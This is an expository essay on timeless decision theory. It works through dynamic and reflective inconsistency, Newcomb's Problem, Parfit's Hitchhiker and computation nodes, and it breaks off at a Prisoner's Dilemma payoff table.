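Yudkowsky thought of the variant when he saw a reference to a paper titled something like "Dynamic inconsistency can lead to negative information values", before he had read even the abstract. He could not later say whose paper it was. Of the works that fit, *The Value of Information When Preferences Are Dynamically Inconsistent* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2000) has the closest title. It reviews cases where an agent does best to avoid free information. Other possibilities include Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) and Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988), which has a less similar title but explains the connection most clearly.

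An agent is dynamically inconsistent if the choice she prefers in advance differs from the one she will make at the time, even though she learns nothing relevant in between. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Holding both preferences violates the *independence* condition of expected utility theory, which requires someone who prefers one gamble to another to also prefer a 34% chance of playing the first to a 34% chance of playing the second. Each gamble in the second choice is a 34% chance of playing the gamble with the same prize in the first choice.

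Suppose someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon, and the game ends without a prize if the die shows more than 34. Otherwise a switch determines the prize. One setting pays $2,400, and the other gives a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Before noon, a person with these preferences would pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, she would pay another penny to move it back, and would then have spent two pennies to return to the original setting.

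The same preferences give her a reason to avoid information. Suppose she has to set the switch once, and someone offers to tell her the result of the roll first. If she declines, she will choose the gamble and have a 33% chance of $2,500. She knows that if she accepts and the game continues, she will choose the sure $2,400. Accepting therefore gives her a 34% chance of $2,400 overall, which she likes less, so she would rather not be told. Wakker argues that every violation of independence leads to some choice of this kind. He stresses that the argument does not assume that she approves of her later choice in advance. She foresees that choice but cannot commit now to a different one, so she can influence the result only by controlling what her later self learns.

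The same thing can happen to people whose priorities shift with time. In *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, Kuehn and Wambach try to explain why people turn down free genetic tests whose results nobody else would see. In their model, people use strategies to hold themselves to their plans, and news of a serious illness can make those strategies fail. Galanis (2021) lists both dynamic consistency and a positive value of information among the attractive properties of expected utility theory, but the two are distinct. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* gives the further conditions under which a dynamically consistent agent always prefers more informative signals. These conditions do not imply independence, but the paper, unlike Wakker, also considers agents who want information for its own sake.

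Yudkowsky took the negative value of the friend's news as a further reason to call causal decision theory dynamically inconsistent, since "it quacks like that duck". The resemblance is only partial, because hearing about the order of moves changes what is in box B, whereas hearing about the die does not change how it landed. Wakker requires that receiving the information change nothing else relevant, and the friend's early offer fails that condition. He also admits that his defense can look circular, because one can always answer a case of unwelcome information by saying that something else must have changed. The same worry applies to the causal theorist's appeal to hidden costs. If every loss from learning counts as a cost of learning, the principle that free information never hurts no longer rules anything out.

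Yudkowsky considers a related objection from causal theorists about the original Newcomb's Problem. They say that a causal reasoner who would bind herself in advance to taking one box never changes her preferences between outcomes, and that she wants to bind herself only to influence the Predictor.

The philosopher Edward McClennen described a game with this feature. Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column then does better by exploiting Row, whatever Row chose. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column could visibly rule out exploitation, Row would trust her, and they would get 4 and 3. Column would pay for such a commitment, but only to influence Row, since she does not expect to change her own mind.

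Yudkowsky replies that the Predictor foresees spontaneous one-boxers as easily as committed ones, so people who decide on the spot to take one box get the same million as people who bound themselves a week before. He sees no good reason to pay to decide early if it brings no better result than making the same decision late. A causal theorist will object that only the early decision caused the million. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why she is inconsistent but doesn't make her consistent.

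Yudkowsky answers the objection with a parallel case against the evidential rule, which he calls Newcomb's Soda. In a blind test, half the subjects drink a soda that gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. An evidential reasoner who chooses after drinking values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. If she is asked to commit before drinking, she values them at $500,000 and $501,000 and commits to vanilla. She could defend the switch by saying that the two decisions give different evidence about the soda. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who rejects her defense should also reject the causal reasoner's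 claim that her early and late decisions have different effects.

A convinced causal theorist need not accept the parallel. She thinks an act should be chosen for its effects, not for its value as news, so she has a reason to allow one defense and not the other. Yudkowsky concedes at this point in his paper that he has not yet justified judging decisions by outcomes alone, and his answer about the friend's news needs the same justification. That answer compares a causal reasoner who loses by listening with another agent who hears the same words and loses nothing. The comparison counts against the causal reasoner only if the Predictor treats both agents fairly.

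## Which problems are fair tests of a way of deciding

To justify judging decisions by their outcomes, Yudkowsky asks what a causal reasoner would think of her own decision rule if she could replace it. She might be a program that can rewrite its code, or a person comparing theories of choice. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, by her own standards, she does not wish she had a different way of deciding.

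Reflective inconsistency is broader than dynamic inconsistency. Every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes her later self would decide differently, but the reverse is not always true. Adopting a new rule for deciding also goes further than precommitting to one particular choice. Yudkowsky knew of no general formula for the expected utility of a way of deciding, so he looked for reflective inconsistency one problem at a time.

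### A causal reasoner who would rewrite herself

Suppose a causal reasoner hears that she will face Newcomb's Problem next week, and the Predictor has not yet examined her. She can keep her decision rule or add an exception so that she takes only box B in Newcomb's Problem. She adds the exception because, by her own rule, doing so causes the Predictor to fill box B, which is also why she would precommit. She is reflectively inconsistent because she prefers another rule to her own, even if she can think of a third rule that she likes better still.

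A causal reasoner could avoid this by valuing causal reasoning more than any sum of money. The writer Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only box A, and Yudkowsky imagines a causal reasoner who is similarly proud enough to refuse the Predictor's bribe. He calls such an agent consistent only in a trivial sense, because she assigns enormous utility to keeping her rule.

An agent who wants only the money has no reason to care whether she settles on one box at 7 a.m. or 8 a.m., if both bring her the million. Yudkowsky gives this answer to the causal theorist who says that early and late decisions differ in what they cause. An agent comparing rules in advance considers what she would receive under each rule, regardless of how the rule produces that result.

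### The Alphabetical Box

An agent may wish for another way of deciding even when its own is not at fault. In a case that Yudkowsky calls the Alphabetical Box, a superintelligent being shows an agent box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save the child would not satisfy the being, because it reads her thoughts and would see that she had weighed the consequences. A human parent might be unable to comply, but a program that could edit its own code would be sensible to make itself choose alphabetically for that one hour. In a gentler version, box A is opaque and holds a million dollars only if the Predictor expects the agent to choose alphabetically.

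An expected utility maximiser wishes for a different rule in both versions, but this hardly shows that choosing alphabetically is wiser than weighing consequences. The being favors one way of thinking, whatever choice it produces. Yudkowsky therefore treats reflective inconsistency as a fault only on fair problems. He calls a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents shows poor judgment. The agent must also do worse systematically and know beforehand that she will, so that bad luck and surprises don't count against her.

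That definition gives the purpose of fairness but no way to recognise a fair problem. Finding that some agents do worse and know it doesn't show that a problem is fair. For example, carriers of the gene CGTA who chew gum die more often than non-carriers who don't, and they can know this in advance, but a carrier wishes she had different genes, not a different way of deciding.

### Acts, decisions and traits

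To judge whether a problem is a fair test, Yudkowsky looks at its *mechanism*, the steps that lead from facts about an agent to what she gets. A problem is *action-determined* if its outcomes depend on the agent only through acts she has already performed. It is *decision-determined* if they depend on her only through what she decides or would decide, not on how she reaches the decision. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since an agent's acts carry out her decisions.

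In Newcomb's Problem, the Predictor forecasts the agent's choice at 7 a.m., and she makes it at 8 a.m. Both the forecast and her act affect her payoff. The forecast comes before she acts, so the problem is not action-determined. But nothing about her except her choice affects the payoff, so the problem is decision-determined. An agent who takes one box because she dislikes the color of the other gets the same million as one who takes one box after careful reasoning.

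Nozick's original version differs because he specified in a footnote that the Predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by flipping a coin. An agent who takes only box B because of a coin flip then gets nothing, while one who reasons her way to the same choice gets a million. Yudkowsky removes this difference by assuming that the Predictor can forecast coin flips too.

| Problem | What the outcome depends on | Action-determined | Decision-determined |
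|---|---|---|---|
| The weather bets | The bet she makes and the weather | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's Problem | Her choice and a forecast of it | No | Yes |
| Nozick's 1969 version | Also whether she flips a coin | No | No |
| The chewing-gum problem | Whether she chews and whether she has the gene | No | No |
| The Alphabetical Box | How she reaches her choice | No | No |

Whether a problem is decision-determined depends on the mechanism that produces the outcomes, because a record of past results can mislead. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Nearly everyone has chosen vaccine A and been ill for a week, while the few who chose vaccine B were ill for a month. But suppose that vaccine B causes only a day's illness in people with a certain gene, and by coincidence nobody with that gene has tried it. The outcome then depends on a person's genes as well as her choice, even though everyone who made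 the same choice has so far had the same result. People who make the same choice may also get different amounts in a decision-determined problem. If the Predictor fills box B for one-boxers with a probability of 90%, some will find it empty, but they all have the same chance of finding it full.

### Gloria

Yudkowsky next imagines an agent called Gloria, who fully understands the mechanism of any decision-determined problem she faces. For each possible decision, she works out what an agent who makes it can expect to receive, then makes the decision with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's Problem, she takes one box because she finds that agents who do so can expect more than agents who take both. Because Gloria is defined this way, no agent can expect to do better than her on a decision-determined problem.

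A causal reasoner who can bind herself to taking one box does as well as Gloria if she learns of the game early enough to do so before the Predictor moves. If she learns of it only afterward, she sees no point in binding herself, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Gloria still gets the million in that case, because the Predictor foresaw that she would decide to take one box whenever she faced the problem. If the Predictor never errs, an early warning is therefore worth $999,000 to this causal reasoner and nothing to Gloria.

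Gloria can leave box A behind without believing that her act will put money in box B, though Randy, a causal agent watching her, may think she believes this. She only has to know which decisions go with which payoffs, and Yudkowsky remarks that a short computer program could make her choices.

Yudkowsky explains the causal reasoner's losses with another example. Randy can press a brown button that pays $1,000 or an orange one that pays $10,000, but pressing the orange button also cancels a $1,000,000 deposit due to him on Wednesday. If he ignores the deposit, he will press the orange button and end up $991,000 poorer than if he had pressed the brown one. Yudkowsky thinks a causal reasoner makes a similar omission in Newcomb's Problem by ignoring the link between the kind of choice she makes and the forecast. A causal theorist would reply that the orange button cancels Randy's deposit, whereas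 taking box A removes nothing from box B.

Yudkowsky also argues that a causal agent who might meet such problems without warning would resolve to do what Gloria would do in all of them, and so turn herself into Gloria. But she has a reason to copy Gloria only when the forecast comes after her resolution. If the Predictor examined her yesterday and she makes her resolution today, then by her own standards the resolution can't change the forecast, and taking one box would only lose her $1,000.

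### What follows about information

Yudkowsky claims that causal agents never assign a negative value to information on action-determined problems. He gives no proof, but Skyrms's causal version of Good's theorem supports him. In these problems, outcomes depend on an agent only through her acts, so nobody has filled or emptied a box based on a prediction of what she will do once she knows more.

Good's other conditions still apply. The rich uncle who pays for an unopened letter responds only to an act, but reading the letter is not free because it forfeits his payment. Ann's coin bet is action-determined too, but she may have reason to look away because she doubts her later judgment. The claim therefore holds when the information is free and the agent is certain that she will follow her rule. It does not cover the friend's news about whether the Predictor moves first, because a Predictor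 who moves first acts on a forecast.

Gloria also has nothing to gain from ignorance in that case, since she takes one box whatever she hears. But Yudkowsky defines her only for problems she fully understands, so her success doesn't show that an agent who is unsure how the Predictor works, or how she herself decides, can never lose by learning more. Her success also doesn't extend to problems with rivals who respond to what an agent knows instead of what she will decide, because her knowledge is neither an act nor a decision. Gloria's method doesn't even cover the chewing-gum problem.

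Yudkowsky wanted a general theory that would agree with Gloria wherever her method applies and with the causal rule on action-determined problems. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) later proposed a successor to timeless decision theory and claimed that its followers "assign non-negative value to information". They did not restrict this claim to agents with full knowledge, and Gloria's case alone does not establish a claim that broad.

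### Parfit's Hitchhiker

A causal theorist may object that the purpose of deciding is to choose acts with good effects, and that a Predictor who responds to the decision itself is arbitrary. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which such a response is not arbitrary.

A traveler's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. She can't pay him now, but she promises a large reward if he takes her home. She can't lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. She also never does anything that will be worse for her. Once she is home, paying would be worse for her than keeping the money, so she knows she would break her promise. The driver can see this too, and he leaves her there. He would have rescued her if she had been someone who keeps such promises.

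Yudkowsky makes the driver entirely selfish. The rescue costs the driver $20 in food and gas, and the reward is $100. He has no wish to reward irrational people or punish clever ones. He might as well be sorting boxes, some of which produce $100 when he takes them out of the desert and others nothing.

People can read each other to some extent, though not as well as Parfit's driver can. Yudkowsky likes to imagine that the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an artificial agent whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

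Yudkowsky holds that if other people's treatment of an agent depends even slightly on what they expect her to decide, the causal calculation is at least slightly wrong. Whether this changes her best choice depends on how they use their guesses. Suppose that half of all stranded travelers would pay. With Yudkowsky's amounts, the driver profits from rescuing anyone whose chance of paying is above 20%, so he rescues everyone unless his reading of a traveler's face is right more than 80% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, he rescues 90% of those who would pay and 10% of those who would not. A traveler who values rescue at $1,000,000 can then expect to gain 0.9 × $999,900 = $899,910 if she is someone who pays and $100,000 if she is not.

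A causal theorist can reply that people usually judge a stranger by her reputation, so a causal reasoner has a reason to pay the driver today, since doing so may cause others to trust her tomorrow. This helps only if others judge her by her past acts alone. Suppose she will face Newcomb's Problem exactly five times. In the fifth round she has no reason to protect her reputation, so she will take both boxes, and the Predictor knows it. She then has nothing to gain by taking one box in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

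The real-life version of the hitchhiker's problem isn't strictly decision-determined, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay but are wrong. The real-life problem isn't action-determined either if the driver can tell anything about what the traveler will do.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for judging by outcomes predates Yudkowsky's paper. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* takes its title from a taunt in which one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Schwarz notes in a blog post with the same title that this is the only argument for taking one box that Arif Ahmed discusses at length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

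Gibbard and Harper had already answered in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards the irrational, then the irrational will get rich. Lewis agreed. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. He called the irrational choice "pre-rewarded" to make clear that it does not cause the money to be there.

Lewis then tried to construct a case that would force one-boxers to accept this moral too. Suppose the Predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that the evidential rule forbids. If the rule forbids taking both boxes, then taking both becomes a sign that the million is there, so the rule recommends it after all. The same contradiction arises if the rule forbids taking one box. Such a Predictor is therefore impossible, and an evidential reasoner can't be in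 the two-boxer's position of knowing, as she chooses, that only the irrational choice brings a fortune. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, reluctantly called the dispute a standoff.

Yudkowsky replies to Gibbard and Harper by describing a real prejudice. If the Predictor hated everyone who reasons as Gloria does, it would leave box B empty for them whatever they were going to choose. They would then take both boxes, since leaving box A behind would gain them nothing. The Predictor in Newcomb's Problem has no such dislike of causal reasoners. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the problem "punishes two-boxers", not rational agents, since the Predictor would fill box B for any causal reasoner it expected to take only that box.

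In a 1999 book, Joyce gave a more patient defense of the causal theorist's choice to take both boxes. In his example, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene refuses the extra thousand. Rachel admits to Irene that she wishes she were more like her. But on Joyce's account, Rachel knew that she was the type who takes the money and that the predictor knew it too, so the thousand was the most she could get and she was right to take it. She envies Irene's options without approving of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky points out that Rachel would need only the disposition to make Irene's choice to have Irene's options. Rachel's envy is like a gum-chewer's envy of people without the gene only if she treats her own disposition to choose as a fixed trait.

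Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem*, defends the comparison with traits. In his example, Bluecomb, an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box for anyone who appears to have blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both. One-boxers will be much richer, but each person gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Wells then supposes that the Predictor in Newcomb's Problem uses a brain scan and fills the opaque box for people with a certain neural property that one-boxers tend to have. He concludes that one-boxers get rich because of their opportunities, and that comparing riches is fair only if everyone has had the same opportunities.

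To show that such comparisons sometimes work, he describes a game in which they favor causal reasoners. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or with a pointless payment of $3,000. A predictor forecasts her choice and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast is "free", and off if it holds the bill and the forecast is "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. She may see the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

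If the predictor never errs, an evidential reasoner who has seen the light calculates as follows:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take the box free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

She will therefore pay for the box whichever way the light is set, and lose $2,000 on average. If she doesn't see the light, she takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. Seeing the light is worth −$3,000 to her, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing it and loses $1,000 on average. A causal reasoner looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

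Some philosophers would excuse the evidential reasoner because she could avoid the loss by binding herself to a plan. Wells answers that causal reasoners in the same game can't bind themselves either, yet still do better. *Functional Decision Theory* could make a similar argument about the friend's news, since a one-boxer who can't bind herself still keeps her million after hearing it. Wells would answer that the one-boxer had a better opportunity.

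*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends the evidential rule by denying that Wells has described a problem in which his main claim is true. It distinguishes four problems that his example might represent and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal ones in all of them. Whichever side is right, the game gives no reason to reject Gloria's choices. Paying for the box never changes what is in it, so she takes it free and has no reason to pay the $2,000 fee.

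Many one-boxers reason more like Gloria than like evidential theorists. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's Problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers gave the evidential argument. They appealed instead to the benefits of committing to one box, and many agreed that their argument would apply even if both boxes were transparent.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts for his own reasons, but a device he doesn't know about would have forced the same act if he had wavered. Philosophers who use these cases usually hold that he had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this description can't also excuse two-boxers for lack of opportunity.

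### Outcomes as the standard

Wells points out that one form of the argument from riches assumes its conclusion. If "expected return" means the average amount that people who make a choice receive, then the rule to maximise it is just the evidential rule. Yudkowsky's argument is less circular, because it begins with what the causal reasoner herself would prefer before the forecast.

He also thinks that rejecting a new rule because its choices look absurd is circular, since people judge absurdity by the rule they already follow. His example is Abby, who chooses sensibly except when she has exactly four options. Then she takes the one that comes first alphabetically, which feels right to her. When her options are a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000, a 10% chance of $10 and an 8% chance of $100, she takes the 8% chance. Without the chance of $10, she would take the 90% chance of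 $10,000. Having an extra option that she doesn't want costs her almost $9,000 on average. By comparing results, she can discover the mistake and correct her rule.

Yudkowsky sees the same fault in a causal reasoner who would do better without the option of taking both boxes. He appeals to the principle that a prudent agent should not pay to have fewer options, which is closely related to the principle that she should not pay to avoid free information. Both principles have exceptions when other people respond to what she can or will do. In McClennen's example, Column gains by giving up an option because Row then trusts her, and this need not mean that Column reasons badly. Abby's case also differs from the causal reasoner's because Abby can see her mistake at any time, while a causal reasoner who first considers Newcomb's Problem after the Predictor has left sees no benefit in changing her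 rule.

The Alphabetical Box shows that wishing for a different rule does not prove the old one faulty. Yudkowsky therefore has to add that Newcomb's Problem is fair because the Predictor responds only to decisions. A causal theorist will call the problem unfair because she can no longer affect the forecast. Each side counts as fair the problems on which its own agents do best, and to that extent the standard assumes what it should prove. Yudkowsky says he has shown only that followers of the causal rule are reflectively inconsistent on some problems, including real ones, not that the rule is irrational. He leaves readers to judge how much that inconsistency matters.

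Parfit's Hitchhiker is a good reason to think it matters how an agent fares when others treat her according to what they expect her to decide. People do treat each other this way, and an agent who needs an early warning or a friend to withhold information in order to cope is at a practical disadvantage, even if each of her choices follows correctly from her rule.

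## How the theory represents linked choices

Gloria finds the best decision because Yudkowsky stipulates that she knows which payoff goes with each decision. Other agents have to work this out. Pearl's method isn't enough for them, because cutting the arrow into a choice also cuts the choice's link with any earlier forecast of it. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the agent's computation. He first argues for such variables using cases that involve no choice.

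### Two envelopes and two calculators

Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, an assistant will roll another die and add its result to the number in the envelope. The two totals are correlated because both include the first roll. A modeller who treats the places separately misses this. She correctly reasons that each total could be anything from 2 to 12, but her diagram only has an arrow from each assistant's die to that assistant's total, and nothing connects Mongolia with Neptune.

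By this diagram, the chance of a total of 10 in Mongolia and a total of 4 on Neptune is 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The true chance is zero, because a total of 10 in Mongolia requires at least a 4 in the envelope, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5.

The diagram breaks the *Markov condition*. In Pearl's method, each variable depends on the variables whose arrows lead into it and on a background factor that stands for everything else affecting it. A diagram meets the Markov condition if these background factors are all independent of one another:

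p(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) = p(u₁) · p(u₂) · … · p(uₙ)

Here the background factor for each total is the number in the envelope, which is the same in both places. Multiplying one factor for each variable, as Yudkowsky did with the wet sidewalk, gives correct probabilities only when the condition holds.

Adding the number in the envelope as a variable, with an arrow to each total, fixes the diagram. Anyone who knows that number learns nothing more about the Neptune total from hearing the Mongolian one, so the number *screens off* one total from the other. Yudkowsky follows Pearl in treating an unexplained correlation as a sign that a diagram is incomplete. If two coins in distant places landed the same way a thousand times in a row, we would look for an effect of one coin on the other, or for something that affected both.

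The next example replaces the shared die with a shared calculation. Two calculators, again in Mongolia and on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. They will show their answers at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. You have inspected every transistor in both and found them in working order. You haven't done the multiplication, but a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

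You already know every physical fact that could affect the two screens. In a diagram with only physical variables, this knowledge would screen off one screen from the other, and the chance that both show 669,186 would be 25%. You would put it at 50%, since you expect the screens to match. Two bets that Yudkowsky describes bring out the difference:

| Bet | Value with only physical variables | Value if the screens must match |
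|---|---|---|
| Pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 | $25 | $0 |
| Pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

No sensible person would pay ten cents for the first bet, but anyone should pay $2 for the second because it wins whichever answer is right.

The wrong diagram also leads you to misjudge the value of information. Suppose you can bet $10 at even odds on what Neptune's screen will show. The bet is worth nothing to you now, but if you could see the Mongolian screen first, you would be sure to win $10. Seeing it is therefore worth $10, but if your diagram had only physical variables, you would think it was worth nothing.

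### Computation nodes

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what you know, such as the result of a long multiplication. Yudkowsky represents it with a *computation node*, a variable that stands for the unknown output of an abstract computation and has arrows to every physical process that depends on it. In the example of the two calculators, a node for 678 × 987 has an arrow to each screen. The factory that made both calculators can't explain why the screens would agree, because you have already examined everything it contributed to them.

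You can learn the value of such a node only through a physical process, such as reading one of the screens, using a pocket calculator or working it out on paper. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* extends the idea to calculators that sometimes make errors. If three of them multiply 123 by 456, and two show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086, we treat all three readings as evidence about one correct answer.

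Some statisticians object that a product is a fixed number and so has no probability. Yudkowsky replies that the result of a die already rolled and sealed in an envelope is fixed too. He also offers a choice between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Anyone sensible would choose the first, and would thereby treat the probability that the product is 669,186 as lower than 15/16, the chance of being shot under the second option.

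The node for the abstract computation represents a person's ignorance. It belongs in the diagram because her ignorance about the two screens follows the same rules as ignorance about a common cause. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that abstract computations exist somewhere and act on physical objects.

He also distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and its output depends on its input. "678 × 987" is a computation, because the input is fixed and only one output is possible. Two machines that run the same program on different inputs therefore run different computations, and their outputs may differ.

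### The agent in her own diagram

Yudkowsky's second addition is to have an agent represent her own decision as the output of a computation. Under Pearl's method, an intervention has no cause within the diagram. Treating a choice as uncaused can be misleading. If doctors decided which patients received a new drug, they might favor healthier patients without noticing, so researchers flip a coin instead. Yudkowsky points out that the coin only has to fall for reasons unconnected with the patients' health, which is the Markov condition again, and need not be random in any deeper sense.

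The causes of a choice matter in Newcomb's Problem too. Yudkowsky describes a version in which the chooser, Andy, has a mind that runs on a computer. At 7 a.m., experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy, and put the million in box B only if the copy takes that box alone. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. He and the copy go through the same steps from the same starting state, like the two calculators. An observer who knew Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., but couldn't work out what he would do, would still expect the two choices to match. The diagram therefore needs a computation node with one arrow to Andy's act and another to the copy's.

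Yudkowsky contrasts this diagram with the reasoning of Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. When Bob sees a player take only one box, he confidently predicts that it contains a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he removes the arrow leading into his act and treats the contents of the box as unconnected with it. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should use one diagram for everyone else and another for himself. Bob can answer that he must now work out what his act would bring about, which he never needed to ask as a spectator. Yudkowsky is right that Bob treats himself as a special case, but it doesn't follow that a chooser must reason as a spectator does. Yudkowsky also notes that someone can accept the diagram as a description of the game without accepting his rule for playing it.

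The gum problem needs a different diagram. Yudkowsky imagines a population in which the gene CGTA determines which of two computations a person carries out. Non-carriers run one that outputs "avoid gum", and carriers run one that outputs "chew gum". The gene has no effect on what either computation outputs. If the carriers' computation were to output "avoid gum", all the carriers would avoid it, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, so a person who thinks this through has no reason to refuse the gum.

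### The decision procedure

The *timeless decision procedure* is to consider each possible output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out, work out the expected utility if the computation had that output, and return the best one. If C is the computation node, the formula is

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do C = a)

The timeless formula has "do C = a" where the causal formula has "do a". C is the node for the reasoner's computation. When a timeless reasoner sets C, the new value passes along every arrow out of it, to her own act and to any forecast or copy that depends on the same computation.

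*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gave a fuller formula a year before the paper. In the notation used here, the agent picks the act a that maximises

Σ u(x) · P(this computation yields a □→ x | rest of universe)

where □→ means "if this were so, then that would be so". The sum is the same, but this version also has two details that the shorter one leaves out.

"This computation" refers to the calculation that the formula describes. Yudkowsky uses a technique from the logician Kurt Gödel for writing formulas that refer to themselves, which lets the agent suppose each output in turn. Without it, she would have to predict her own choice before making it, and that prediction would contain another prediction, and so on forever.

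The condition "rest of universe" includes the known starting state of the computation. Taking that state as given screens off the agent's genes, her upbringing and whatever else shaped how she decides, leaving only the computation's output open.

The 2010 paper describes expected utility as "conditional upon" the output, while the earlier post describes intervening on the output. This makes no difference in Newcomb's Problem because no arrow leads into the computation node, and observing a node with no incoming arrows has the same consequences as setting it. Conditioning and intervening can give different results once the agent has seen something that depends on the output.

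The early complaint that the paper never states its full algorithm is correct. Yudkowsky describes the procedure in words but postpones the formal version because he wants to add some steps first. He relates these steps to "ratifiability", the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's test of whether an agent would still prefer her choice on learning that she had made it. The rest of the paper defends the central idea and discusses free will, but never adds the steps. The central rule is clear enough to write as a formula, but the paper also lacks a general method for drawing the diagram and a way of assigning probabilities to unknown outputs. For the probabilities, Yudkowsky suggests asking a mathematician for the time being.

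### Newcomb's Problem with a computation node

Andy can now apply the procedure. If C outputs "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill box B, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If C outputs "both boxes", the copy takes both, the experimenters leave box B empty, and Andy gets $1,000. So he takes one box.

The Predictor can use a shortcut instead of running an exact copy. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss used one to see that the numbers from 1 to 100 total 5,050 without adding them one by one. A shortcut that is certain to give Andy's answer depends on C just as a copy does. For a method that is only usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from C to the forecast and attaches a probability of error. The expected values are then the same as those an evidential reasoner would calculate.

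Andy might also be unsure whether the forecast depends on his computation. Suppose it does with probability s, and that otherwise box B is full with a fixed probability b. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × (s + (1 − s)b), and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − s)b. He should take one box if s is above 0.001, whatever b is.

A timeless agent could take both boxes after hearing the friend's late news if the Predictor had not foreseen the news. The news is an input, so an agent who has heard it runs the same algorithm but a different computation from the one the Predictor forecast.

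### Determining without changing

A causal theorist will say that nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can change what is in box B, and Yudkowsky agrees. Something changes if it is one way at one time and another way later, as when an egg is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. Box B doesn't change, because it is either full or empty the whole time. The future doesn't change in this sense either, because each future moment happens only once and in only one way. People who say they changed the future usually mean that they expected one thing and later came to expect another.

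Yudkowsky therefore wants decision theorists to talk about *determining* outcomes instead of changing them. A choice determines an outcome if the outcome depends on it, even if the outcome was never different. This explains the word "timeless" in the theory's name. Andy's act and the copy's act both depend on the output of one computation, regardless of which act comes first.

In 1974 the mathematics writer Martin Gardner proposed a version of Newcomb's Problem meant to make the case for taking both boxes vivid. Box B is transparent and holds a piece of paper with a large number on it. The player gets a million dollars if the number is prime, but she cannot check whether it is. The Predictor has chosen a prime number only if it expects her to take box B alone. Gardner thought it obvious that no act of will could turn a composite number into a prime one. Yudkowsky accepts this and adds that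 no act of will can change the output of the player's own computation either. On his view, her choice still determines which number the Predictor wrote down.

A settled future can still depend on people's choices, though many people fear otherwise. The laws of physics may settle what a person will do, but they do so through her brain and her reasoning, which are physical. Yudkowsky describes a different world, where an alien author has written a novel and uses hidden machinery to make living people act it out. The novel includes the Second World War, so if Hitler refused to start it, the machinery would alter his mind or find another German to take his place. In that world the war doesn't depend on anyone's decision. As far as anyone knows, our world has no such machinery.

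These points answer the objection that a fixed outcome can't depend on a choice. But a two-boxer can accept that choices determine some fixed outcomes and still deny that a choice at 8 a.m. determines a forecast made at 7 a.m. To persuade her, Yudkowsky must also argue that an agent should treat the shared computation, not her physical act, as what she is choosing.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma between similar players

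That claim matters even without a Predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating and without playing again. These are one player's payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

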